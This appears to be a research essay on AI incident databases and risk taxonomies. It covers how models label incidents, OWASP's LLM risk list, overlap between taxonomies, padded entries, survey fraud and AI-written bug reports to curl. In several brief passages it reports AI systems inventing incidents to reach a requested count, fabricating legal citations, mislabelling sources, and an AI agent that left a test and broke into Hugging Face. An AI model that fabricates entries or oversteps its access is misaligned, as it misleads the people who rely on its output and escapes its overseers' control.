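The MIT AI Incident Tracker depends on this kind of labelling. The tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) sends each incident in AIID to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. In the first request, Claude summarises the incident and assigns its cause and risk category. In the second, it rates the severity of ten types of harm. The second request leaves out the commentary in the original reports, which had led to mistakes. The tool also saves a short reason for each decision so people can trace errors.

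Mylius's validation consisted of preliminary spot checks, which suggested that about 20% of severity ratings were one or two points away from the rating a person would give. He gave no equivalent figure for the risk categories, and advised readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative until a further study was complete. In their self-harm study, Mengesha and colleagues found that their language-model assessor's results fell within the range of a human panel's, but they called the comparison a sanity check because it had so few data points.

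*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a model to classify each AIID incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This reduces random variation, but a model that misunderstands a definition can make the same mistake all three times.

### The test of OWASP's list

OWASP is best known for ranked lists of security risks, and companies use its Top 10 for applications built on large language models to decide what to defend against. Before OWASP published the 2026 edition that August, the list's two leaders checked its ranking against real cases in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026). They had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 candidate categories. Most of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, and 342 came from the AIAAIC Repository.

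The accuracy of the labels varied widely by category. For prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input, 93% of the labels were correct, compared with 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which many systems store and search text. Lambros and Wilson found that accuracy depended on how clearly a category's definition distinguished it from similar ones. For example, attackers often expose a system's hidden instructions so that they can write a better injection, so many incidents involve two categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three, and people had as much trouble as the models choosing one.

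More than a third of the incidents (2,394) fitted none of the categories on the list. The search had also brought in biased hiring tools, surveillance systems and other subjects that the list was never meant to cover, so this is weaker evidence against the list than it seems. It does show that annotators need a "none" option. Lambros and Wilson's baseline classifier never chose "none", although about 38% of the hand-checked incidents belonged there, so it inflated the counts of the real categories.

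Lambros and Wilson also classified a second set of 46 incidents, which another OWASP group had collected independently, and reproduced 26% of the label assignments. They describe this as modest corroboration, which seems generous. But the set was small and consisted entirely of incidents with AI agents, so it is unclear whether the low figure was due to the categories, the classifier or the choice of incidents.

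One reviewer produced the answer key for 1,200 incidents, first labelling each one without seeing the models' votes, then making a final decision after seeing them. The first labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final labels differed in 553 cases, or 46%. The reviewer seems to have moved towards the models on several hundred incidents. Some of those changes were probably corrections, but nobody can tell how many.

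The same effect explains why Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure for AIR. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels while doing so. Such a review can catch errors and omissions, but it cannot show how often two people would choose the same label independently. A kappa calculated from it would have looked impressive without measuring independent agreement.

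### AIID's taxonomies and its policy for new ones

AIID hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that, as of July 2026, none of them had been applied to the full database. Mylius's tool did label the whole collection as it stood in April 2025, but a model assigned those labels and they have had limited checking. The proportions that come from filtering AIID by one taxonomy may therefore not hold for the incidents without labels.

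The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles for accepting new taxonomies. Categories should correspond to incidents or hazards already in the database, definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and the taxonomy's creators should document how they developed the categories. The policy also gives preference to taxonomies that someone has already applied to all the relevant incidents and will keep applying to new ones. Other principles cover neutrality, licensing and machine-readable formats.

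The policy's requirements are sensible, but they do not include a figure for agreement between annotators or a test on withheld incidents. A proposer could meet them with clear definitions that two careful annotators would still apply differently. Requiring both results on, say, 100 random incidents would add a few days' work.

### Estimating how much is missing

Taxonomists can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict how often future incidents will need a new category. The estimate is the number of categories that contain exactly one incident, divided by the total number of coded incidents. If 200 incidents have been coded and 6 categories contain only one each, about 6/200, or 3%, of further incidents will need a new category.

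Of the 200 incidents, 6 are the only ones in their categories. If any one of those 6 had been left out, the other 199 incidents would not have supplied its category. An incident chosen at random therefore had a 3% chance of being the only source of its category, and the next incident should have about the same chance of needing a new category. Because this estimate is based on only 6 incidents, the true chance could easily be half or double that.

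The estimate measures the share of future incidents that will fit no existing category, not the number of missing categories. The missing 3% might all belong to one category or be spread over a dozen. The estimate also depends on counting each incident only once. If a category's only incident is counted twice, the category appears to have two incidents, which can make the taxonomy look more complete than it is.

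Most importantly, the new incidents have to come from the same kind of source and the same conditions as the old ones. Conditions can change quickly. The AIM records that *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* analysed averaged 12 a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and were largely about driverless cars and facial recognition. Afterwards they averaged 96 a month, and words such as "hallucination" and "jailbreak" became common. A singleton estimate from the earlier records would have been far too low. Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue that a taxonomy based on technical methods and written before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

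### Dangers that have no incidents yet

The worst dangers people fear from AI may never have occurred. A taxonomist who required a real case for every category would have to delete them. OWASP's experts ranked poisoning of an agent's long-term memory 4th among the 20 candidate risks, but it ranked 16th in the incident data, with almost no public cases. Lambros and Wilson argue that expert opinion should outweigh incident counts for threats this new.

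A lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety, especially for a new technology. A taxonomy can include a danger that has not yet caused an incident, as long as the label makes clear that the category rests on an experiment or an argument.

| Basis | What the author has to cite | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | A specific, dated event with a source | The harm has happened |
| Experiment | A published test, with the system and conditions | The harm is possible under those conditions |
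| Argument | Each step from the system to the harm | Somebody has a reason to expect the harm |

An author who includes a category based on argument should also state what event would count as its first case. Otherwise nobody will know when to change the label, and the category can stay on the list whatever happens.

Some unprecedented dangers do not need their own category. Nickerson and colleagues require at least one case for each characteristic in a taxonomy but not for each combination of characteristics, and they hoped that taxonomies would reveal combinations nobody had tried. For example, a taxonomy might have one dimension for who acted and another for the harm. The recorded incidents might include some in which an AI agent acted by itself and some in which many people died, but none in which both happened. The taxonomy could still classify such an incident using its existing categories,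 each of which is based on real cases.

Labels also make a category easy to update when the evidence changes. A few years ago, a category for AI agents that leave a test and attack an outside company would probably have had to rest on experiment or argument. Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, there has been a dated, well-sourced incident to support it.

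## Why taxonomies made without cases resemble one another

People who write AI risk taxonomies without studying incidents often choose the same headings, such as discrimination, privacy, misinformation and misuse. They may agree because those are the real dangers, or because they copied older lists, chose headings broad enough to fit almost any harm, remembered the same news stories or asked similar chatbots for help. The headings alone do not show which of these reasons apply.

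### How alike published taxonomies are

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects published frameworks for classifying AI risks and sorts the risks they contain into its own seven domains and 24 subdomains. For the current edition, described in *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and assigned 87% of the risks to these categories. The frameworks cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20.

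Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) give more detail in *The AI Risk Repository*, an earlier preprint of the same study. Their 2025 update covers 65 documents. The table shows what share of those documents mention each domain and each domain's most and least common subdomains.

| Domain | Documents | Most common subdomain | Least common subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 76% | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs (41% each) | Competitive dynamics (21%) |
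| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 75% | Lack of capability or robustness (56%) | AI welfare and rights (3%) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 71% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (57%) | Fraud and scams (40%) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination (63%) | Unequal performance across groups (17%) |
| Privacy and security | 68% | Loss of privacy (59%) | Security vulnerabilities (37%) |
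| Human-computer interaction | 49% | Loss of human agency (33%) | Overreliance (32%) |
| Misinformation | 46% | False information (37%) | Pollution of the information ecosystem (16%) |

The documents overlap much more in the domains they cover than in the subdomains. About three quarters of them discuss socioeconomic or environmental harm, but no single subdomain of it appears in more than 41%. The full set of percentages implies that two documents picked at random share about two thirds of their domains (about 3) but only about two fifths of their subdomains (about 3.5).

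Even that overlap is close to what chance would produce. If every author had picked the same number of subdomains at random from MIT's list, two documents would share about 3. This comparison slightly understates the resemblance, because MIT's researchers built the list from risks that authors had already named, and authors choosing from all imaginable risks would overlap far less. Still, the published taxonomies resemble one another mainly in their broad headings.

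The figures also depend on the coding. One reviewer coded each risk and put it only in the most relevant subdomain, which can hide further overlap. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether people outside their team would code the risks the same way. They also left out documents in languages other than English, so the sample may be more uniform than the field.

Some of the frameworks rest on cases. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes nine additions and mentions an analysis of real incidents for two of them. One of the other seven is a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI, by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The next table compares its headings with MIT's and with those of a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and others at DeepMind. The matches are approximate, and a dash means only that the taxonomy has no separate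 heading.

| Weidinger and others | MIT | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity | – |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security | – |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | – |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse | Misuse |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | – |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental | Systemic risks |
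| – | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Loss of control; accidents |

Weidinger's list and MIT's are nearly identical apart from MIT's extra domain. The third taxonomy divides the subject quite differently.

### Shared ancestors

The first two columns match because MIT's researchers started from Weidinger's list. They used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers choose an existing framework, sort their material into it, and change the categories wherever something does not fit. They chose Weidinger's because it was among the most cited and most comprehensive. The risks that most often did not fit concerned system failures, security vulnerabilities, and competition or weak governance, so the researchers changed the categories to include them.

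MIT's separate list of causes is also based on earlier work. In 2016, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville classified the ways AI could become dangerous by whether the danger arose before or after deployment, and whether it came from someone's intention, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. MIT's researchers revised his scheme over three rounds and now classify risks by who caused them, whether they meant to, and when. Sidhu and colleagues trace both MIT lists to these two sources.

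One feature that MIT's list inherited from Weidinger's is a single heading for environmental and socioeconomic harm. A data centre's carbon emissions and a translator's lost income have different causes, victims and remedies, so an author who started from cases would have little reason to combine them.

Starting from an existing framework saves time, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it also creates a particular "lens" for viewing everything else. This affects the measurements too, because they compared dozens of frameworks using headings adapted from one of them and may have lost some of the differences in how the others divided up the subject.

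The frameworks in the repository are not independent of one another either. Three of the 65 documents are successive taxonomies by Weidinger and her colleagues, and the 2021 version was the most cited document in the set. At least 27 of the 65 are reviews of earlier literature. Another 25 include little or no description of their method, so readers cannot tell where the categories came from.

Others are now building on MIT's list in turn. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that other organisations have based a controls framework and a governance toolkit on its work. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have also mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to a set of shared taxonomies, including one of risks. Slattery and colleagues encourage such reuse, and suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. A common vocabulary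 helps regulators and companies understand one another, but once people adopt the list for that reason, their agreement with it is no longer evidence that it is right.

### Broad headings and familiar examples

Two authors working independently will produce similar taxonomies if their headings are broad enough. Most of MIT's domains would also apply to the telephone network of 1950. Operators could listen to private calls, callers could spread hoaxes or defraud people, exchanges could fail in an emergency, and automatic switching put operators out of work. Yampolskiy's questions about intention and timing would apply to almost any machine. An author can write such headings without knowing how any AI system has failed.

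Broad headings can also hide disagreement. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to people's freedom from government surveillance. A filter on a chatbot's answers might reduce leaks, but it would not stop a government from watching people with cameras.

Sourced cases make such differences hard to ignore. For example, an author could file two entries from the AI Incident Database, the deepfake of Guernsey's chief minister and Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy motion, under "misinformation". In both, AI allegedly produced something false, and people relied on it or might have.

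| | Guernsey deepfake | Bankruptcy motion |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend to deceive? | Yes, the scammers | No sign of it |
| Did the AI do what its user wanted? | Yes | No |
| Who had to deal with the falsehood? | Residents, police and the chief minister | The court and the other parties |
| Would a better AI system help? | No, the fake would be more convincing | Yes, it would invent fewer authorities |

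Someone who has to file a case of inadvertent falsehood and a case of fraud, and recommend a remedy for each, will want two categories. A careful author could draw this distinction without cases, and MIT's list does draw it. But an author without cases can also stop at "misinformation" and not notice that anything is missing.

Familiar examples probably make the taxonomies more alike. An author who wants an example of an AI system turning on its operator may well remember the 2023 story of the Air Force drone, even though the test never took place. Authors also remember what was in the news while they were writing, and 93% of the frameworks in MIT's current edition appeared after 2020. The size of this effect is unknown. The fields Slattery and colleagues list for their database include each risk's name, description and page number, but not the authors' examples.

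### Answers from language models

An author can now get a taxonomy from a language model in seconds. If models tend to give the same answer, their users will publish similar taxonomies without reading one another's work.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much models' answers vary. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and report 25 of the models in detail. To compare answers, they used software to turn each one into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

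When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

These scores are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and often a length, so they will look similar even if they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers to the same request only when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They separated the ideas once with a language model and once with clustering software.

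| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, from Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, separated by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, separated by clustering | 61% | 32% |

The figures in the top row come from a setting meant to make answers more varied. Much of the apparent sameness, but not all, comes from answering the same request. Answers in general still passed the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as answers with different ideas.

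Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and 12 topics. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers about time, but time was one of the least varied topics. They then tried five rewordings of the prompt that asked for something more original. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that increase could easily have been due to chance. A compiler who asks a chatbot for an original taxonomy might likewise get fresher wording but few new categories.

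Neither paper reports a test in which models wrote a taxonomy, so applying these results to lists of AI risks is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a request for such a list is open-ended and the best-known published lists were probably in the models' training data. If so, a model's taxonomy would draw on the same earlier lists that other taxonomies do. However, chatbots cannot explain all of the similarity, because Weidinger's list and several others are older than ChatGPT.

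Models may build better taxonomies when they have cases to work from. To create a taxonomy of real requests, Jiang and colleagues sorted about 100 by hand into 17 subcategories. GPT-4o then labeled the full set of about 26,000 and flagged anything new, which produced 314 further categories. Many of these may be trivial or overlap, but the model did find things in the requests that were missing from the starting list.

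Researchers could easily test whether working without incidents makes taxonomies more alike. They could ask several models and several people for a taxonomy of AI risks, giving half of each group only the topic and the other half a random sample of incidents. If the taxonomies made without incidents had far more categories in common, that would be evidence that it does. Comparing the models' taxonomies with the people's would show whether models are more uniform than people.

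Schaeffer and colleagues also point to the need for human answers. Models that compare time to a river may be stuck on one idea, or they may reflect what people write, since people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers to settle this, but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

### Whether agreement shows that the categories are right

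Taxonomies made without cases may list the same risks because those risks exist. Documented incidents show that many of the headings describe things that happen.

The frameworks also come from authors in different countries, mainly the United States, Britain, China and Germany, writing about systems from chatbots to hypothetical general intelligence. Even copying can be a good sign, because people tend to reuse categories that work. MIT's researchers tried sorting hundreds of risks from other authors under Weidinger's headings and mostly kept the headings. If the dangers are real, taxonomies should overlap, and one that shared nothing with the others would be suspect.

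This agreement is stronger evidence if the authors worked independently. Suppose an author is twice as likely to include a category if the harm is real as if it is not. One taxonomy with that category then doubles the odds that the harm is real, and five independent taxonomies with it multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32. But if four of the five authors copied the first, all five only double the odds, because the copies would contain the category whether or not the harm was real.

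Most authors fall somewhere between copying and independence. Survey statisticians use a formula for such cases, where *n* is the number of sources and *r* is the average correlation between them:

*effective number of independent sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

With 74 frameworks and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the effective number of independent frameworks is about 9. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 2, and adding more frameworks would never raise it above 2. Nobody can work out the correlation by comparing the headings, because copied headings and independently chosen ones look the same.

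Other evidence could help to separate copying from accurate description:

- **Dates and citations.** Only five of the 74 frameworks appeared in 2020 or earlier, so those five certainly owe nothing to Weidinger's list, whose first version dates from 2021. Researchers could check whether agreement persists among frameworks with no common source.
- **Shared oddities.** Scholars work out which manuscripts descend from which by looking for the same mistakes. The pairing of environmental with socioeconomic harm could serve the same purpose, because nothing about the harms themselves requires it.
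- **Separate derivations.** Several teams could each build a taxonomy from a different random sample of incidents, without consulting a published list. Copying could not easily explain their agreement, and withheld incidents would then show how well each taxonomy works.
- **The incident record.** The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool for finding risks that academics discuss a great deal but that have few documented incidents, and the reverse. A large mismatch would suggest that authors are following one another, though it could also reflect what journalists choose to cover.

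A gap that taxonomies share is harder to explain than an oddity they share. Only 7% of the frameworks in the current edition of MIT's AI Risk Repository cover risks from several AI systems interacting. Authors may have inherited that gap from earlier taxonomies, or they may have written before interacting AI systems were common.

So far, copying is documented for MIT's list and unknown for most of the others. Agreement on a heading such as "privacy" is some evidence that the harm is real, but a single well-sourced incident is better evidence. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the taxonomies divide the risks correctly or that nothing is missing.

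### Grounded taxonomies and the same news

Taxonomies built from incidents can also agree for the wrong reason. Two of the frameworks that MIT added in December 2025 look independent. Li and others built one by analysing 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents and sorting them by the type of harm, how it happened and who suffered it. Stanley and Lettie at MITRE, a US research organisation, built the other by analysing 135 chatbot incidents.

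Public incident records come mostly from the news, so two taxonomies built from different samples of these records could easily include the same famous chatbot failure. Both would then have a category for it, and a reader might mistake one heavily reported event for two separate findings.

Authors can publish the database number of every incident they used. Someone comparing two taxonomies could then easily remove the shared incidents and see which categories still have a case in each.

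## How target counts lead to invented and padded entries

Suppose a foundation pays a small team to deliver a database of 500 AI incidents within a year. Only about 320 events in the project's scope have a date, an identifiable AI system and a source that documents them, so even an exhaustive search would leave the team about 180 entries short.

The team can close the gap honestly by widening its scope, for example by adding two earlier years or more countries, as long as it tells readers about the change. It can also ask the foundation to accept 320 entries. If it does neither, it can only reach the other 180 by padding.

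The team probably won't know that 320 is the limit, because running out of events looks much like not searching hard enough. Incidents also take longer to find as the project goes on. The first 200 might take 20 minutes each because they are famous, while the 300th might take a day in the archives of local newspapers. Splitting an existing entry in two takes five minutes, so padding becomes tempting long before the real events run out, and it would be tempting even if 520 existed.

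### Four forms of padded entry

The examples in the table all start from one made-up event. A chatbot at Eastmere Hospital tells three patients that they can eat before surgery, and the hospital has to postpone their operations. The local newspaper publishes one article about it.

| Form | What the compiler does | Made-up example | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divides one event into entries that cannot stand alone | One entry for each patient | Several entries rely on the same date and the same passage of one article |
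| Repetition | Enters the same event again in other words | "Medical assistant gives unsafe pre-operative advice", from a trade magazine's rewrite | The place, system and harm match an older entry, and both sources have the same origin |
| Relabelling | Enters a hazard or a test as an event | Researchers get the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, and the entry says it endangered patients | The source names no victim, and describes an experiment or something that "could" happen |
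| Invention | Makes up an event | A chatbot at a clinic in the next town tells a man to stop taking insulin | The link fails, or leads to a page that does not mention the event |

These traces show a reviewer which entries to check, but they don't prove padding. Links to real articles also break, and two entries can properly cite the same article if it documents two separate events.

Splitting, repetition and relabelling start from a real source, so a reviewer who only checks that each link works will miss them. Suppose the team gets its 180 entries by splitting (80), repetition (50), relabelling (40) and invention (10). Invented events would then make up only 2% of the database, but all 180 entries, or 36% of it, would add no documented incident.

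Padding also distorts proportions, because compilers will pad where it is easiest. Suppose 64 of the 320 real incidents, or 20%, involve deepfakes. A deepfake campaign may include dozens of posts, each of which could become an entry, so deepfakes might account for half of the 180 extra entries needed to reach 500. The database would then have 154 deepfake entries, or 31% of the total. If the next year's contract asks for 600 entries, the database will also show a 20% rise in incidents, even if the real number is still 320.

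### Padded categories

A taxonomist can face the same problem. Suppose a contract asks for 40 categories and the incidents support only 14. The other 26 could come from three sources:

- **Synonyms.** The author lists both "misleading output" and "deceptive content" without saying how they differ. The same cases fit both, and annotators choose between them more or less at random.
- **Empty combinations.** A taxonomy with four causes, five harms and six industries makes 15 distinctions. If the author lists every combination as a category, it has 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 categories. Many will have names like "accidental environmental harm in education" and no cases.
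- **Subdivisions without cases.** The author divides voice-cloning fraud by whether the scammer imitates a grandchild, an employer or a bank, although the only two cases involve grandchildren. A category with more subdivisions than cases is a sign of this.

An empty category is padding if the author included it only to reach a target count, such as 40, but it may instead cover a clearly labelled danger that has not yet caused an incident.

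### Interviewers who make up interviews

The closest well-studied case is survey research, where interviewers must return a set number of completed interviews and a made-up interview can look just like a real one. *Falsification in Surveys* (DeMatteis, Young and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the evidence on behalf of two American professional associations.

In a 1997–98 survey about sexually transmitted diseases in Baltimore, six interviewers each recorded that between 54% and 85% of the people they approached took part, compared with 31% for all the other interviewers combined. The researchers checked all 451 interviews by those six and concluded that the interviewers had falsified 49% of them.

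Another interviewer, in Kuwait, copied interviews and changed every tenth answer so that nobody would notice. Of his 123 interviews, 122 matched another interview on at least 80% of the answers.

*How Worried Should We Be?* (Castorena, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes an even larger case. The researchers had to cancel and replace more than 650 interviews in a survey of 1,500 people that they oversaw in Venezuela in 2016 and 2017. They judged 460 of these to be fraudulent, even though the interviewers knew they were being monitored and that colleagues had been removed from the project for cheating. Across the wider survey programme that year, the average was 2%, so most interviewers evidently do not cheat, but a few can badly damage a survey.

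It is harder to show that quotas or pay cause the cheating. DeMatteis and colleagues list payment per interview as a risk factor but say that quantitative evidence linking a study's design to falsification is limited. In one comparison they cite, field interviewers paid per case skipped follow-up questions more than telephone interviewers paid by the hour. The telephone interviewers were also supervised much more closely, so pay may not be the reason. Castorena and colleagues do not know how the Venezuelan firm paid its interviewers, and point to the country's insecurity and shortages as other motives.

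An experiment can separate pay from these other influences. In *The Impact of Payment and Respondents' Participation on Interviewers' Accuracy*, Menold, Landrock and colleagues (2018) varied how they paid interviewers in the field. Interviewers paid by the hour departed from the instructions less often and did better work. This is the best evidence here that incentives matter, but the experiment tested the method of payment, not a target. Much of what it measured was also carelessness about recruitment rules.

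DeMatteis and colleagues also explain fraud using three conditions: pressure, opportunity and a way to rationalise the act. A team that is 180 entries short is under pressure, and it has the opportunity if nobody opens its sources. A compiler can rationalise splitting or relabelling by calling it a judgement about scope. Experienced census interviewers behaved similarly. They falsified a smaller share of their work than newcomers did, and tended to do it by recording eligible homes as ineligible, which is much easier to pass off as a mistake than inventing a family.

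Castorena and colleagues conclude that the fake interviews did fairly little damage. The fakes were plausible enough that relationships between answers mostly held up, and averages differed significantly between the survey containing them and the corrected one on at most 13% of questions. This should not reassure users of incident databases, because people often quote the number of entries in a database, and a plausible fake adds to that number as much as an obvious one does. A survey's sample size, by contrast, is fixed in advance and doesn't measure anything about the public.

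### School shootings that never happened

Large numbers of false entries can also appear without a quota. The US Education Department reported that nearly 240 schools had at least one shooting in the 2015–16 school year. For *The School Shootings That Weren't* (2018), reporters at NPR, the American public radio network, contacted all of those schools over three months.

| Result | Schools or incidents |
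|---|---|
| Confirmed by the school or by media reports | 11 |
| School or district said nothing happened, or could not confirm it | 161 |
| Something happened, but it was not a shooting as the survey defined it | at least 4 |
| No reply | about a quarter |

Cleveland's school district accounted for 37 of the false reports. According to the district, 37 schools had reported that someone possessed a knife or a firearm, which was the previous question on the form. Somebody seems to have entered that number on the wrong line. An official in Ventura, California, whose district supposedly had 26 shootings, thought someone had "pushed the wrong button".

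Small error rates produce large errors when a survey asks many people about a rare event. The department asked more than 96,000 schools. If one school in 500 answered "yes" by mistake, that would produce about 190 false reports. Real shootings were far rarer. Child Trends' *Data sources make it difficult to know how many school shootings happen* (2018) cites a gun-safety group's count of 29 and The Washington Post's count of 10 for the same school year. At that error rate, most "yes" answers would be wrong even though nearly every school filled in the form correctly.

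The same arithmetic applies to automated incident databases. The OECD's monitor examines about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and has recently gained about 22 entries a day. If its software wrongly accepted 1% of the events it should reject, about ten of those 22 daily entries would be false.

A reviewer who finds false entries should therefore not assume someone was trying to reach a target. A confusing form could have caused them, and a clearer question would then fix the problem.

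### Paid reports to curl

People also submit false reports when there is money to be won. curl is free software that many other programs use to transfer data over the internet. From 2019, its maintainers offered rewards to people who found security flaws in it. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a blog post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes how the reward program was going by July of that year.

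The programme had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, about $1,100 each. But only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were genuine, and about 20% were what Stenberg calls AI slop. Each report took three or four members of a seven-person team between 30 minutes and three hours each. Rejecting a report that a chatbot may have written in a minute therefore took the team between 1.5 and 12 hours of work in total.

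AI did not create the problem. *curl bug-bounty stats* states that 65.3% of reports did not describe even an ordinary bug, and that it is no surprise that a promise of money attracts luck-seekers.

curl paid only for genuine flaws, so it might seem that nobody had a reason to send false ones. But a false report cost its sender almost nothing. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but the user can open a new account the next week. Paying only for verified results protects the payer's money, and leaves the checkers to bear the cost of everything else.

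The maintainers tried several remedies before ending the rewards. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting that they had used it. Bans failed because people made new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the rewards at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the developers blamed the incentives for the abuse.

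Three months later, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, when the project received about two a week. Almost all were written with some help from AI, and 15–16% were genuine. These figures imply that reports of genuine flaws went from about one every ten weeks to one every 11 days.

Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, and curl's decision to stop paying rewards could not have changed the reports they received. It is impossible to tell how much ending the rewards contributed, because the tools improved at about the same time.

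### Lists written by language models

A compiler who asks a chatbot for 500 incidents also sets a target. A list of 320 falls short of the request, and a language model can invent the other 180 in seconds. Some models will stop early or warn that the list may contain errors, but the compiler can't count on either.

However good the model is, the share of correct entries has an upper limit:

*highest possible accuracy = real events available / entries requested*

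If there are 320 real events, a list of 100 could be entirely correct, but a list of 500 could be at most 64% correct and a list of 1,000 at most 32%. If a model works from memory and can recall only 150 of the events, the limit for 500 entries falls to 30%. Actual accuracy will usually be lower, since the model can make mistakes well before it has listed every real event it could.

The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly through the list. A model will probably list the most famous incidents first, since they appear most often in its training data. Even if someone checks the first 20 entries and finds them all correct, the other 480 may contain many errors.

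Models can produce every form of padding. When Schaeffer and colleagues pressed models for more original metaphors, they got little more than new wording, so a compiler who asks a model for another 100 incidents may well get old ones with new titles. Models can also relabel material that doesn't qualify. One tagged passages from annual reports as actual harm when they described none.

The best-known fabrications are precedents that chatbots made up and lawyers cited in briefs. Damien Charlotin's database shows that courts keep finding them, but it cannot show how often chatbots invent citations, because nobody counts the filings in which every AI-supplied citation was real. Even a known rate for legal research would be of little use for judging lists of incidents, because courts publish their decisions under standard names and numbers, whereas an AI incident may have no agreed name.

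The reports to curl better show how claims written with AI have changed. The share that described real security flaws roughly tripled between mid-2025 and April 2026, and a growing share of the rest described ordinary bugs. Even so, about five in six reports did not identify a real security flaw. These claims were also about software, which a reporter can test by running it. A model cannot rerun an incident such as a car crash, so it can only look for a source.

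Better models do not raise the limit of 320, and they may make padding harder to spot, because a capable model can give an invented incident a plausible company, a consistent date and a sensible account of the harm. A model that can search the web could instead open each source and return a shorter list, as long as the compiler asks for documented events and does not insist on 500.

### AIID's leaderboard

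The AI Incident Database (AIID) publicly ranks its contributors by how much they submit. Sidhu and colleagues say that it uses this leaderboard to encourage more reports and so widen its coverage. The AIID also invites people to submit events even when they are unsure whether they qualify. Both policies favour quantity, so they may have led to padding.

The leaderboard probably has little influence. The 934 anonymous submissions improved nobody's rank. Of the 4,932 from named contributors, Atherton, the lead editor, made 3,336 and Khoa Lam, a former data editor, made 417. The other 121 people made 1,179, an average of about ten each over more than five years, which suggests that few of them are competing hard for rank.

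The leaderboard also removes one motive for splitting one event into several incidents. It has a separate ranking for reports added to existing incidents, so someone who finds a second article about a known event gets credit for attaching it. An editor also has to accept a submission before it becomes an incident.

The concentration of work in one person is more of a concern. Atherton is also one of only two people the site lists as incident editors. He may well apply the rules to his own submissions as strictly as to anyone else's, but outsiders cannot easily tell. This is a weakness in the checking with or without a leaderboard.

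There is no known evidence that anyone padded AIID, though nobody seems to have audited it for padding. The closest finding comes from the self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues, in which half of AIID's matching entries for 2025 were not individual cases. But those entries describe real tests and publications, so they do not suggest an attempt to raise the total.

The same study gives a reason not to infer padding from an incentive. The OECD's monitor has no contributors to reward, yet on that topic it had far more surplus entries than AIID, which has a contributor leaderboard.

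### Targets that do not reward padding

Targets have advantages. Searching for incidents is slow and costs money, and a target gives funders a way to check that their money produced something. Without a target, compilers may stop once they have the famous English-language cases. Rewards can also work, since curl's programme found 81 real flaws for less than many companies pay one engineer in a year.

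Some employers set each worker a monthly target for reporting near misses. This can help where people see dangers daily and do not bother to mention them. But a worker who has seen nothing by the last day of the month still has to hand in a report, and may write up a trailing cable that was never in anyone's way. The manager then cannot tell whether reports have risen because the site is more dangerous, because workers are more observant, or because they are filing reports just to meet the target.

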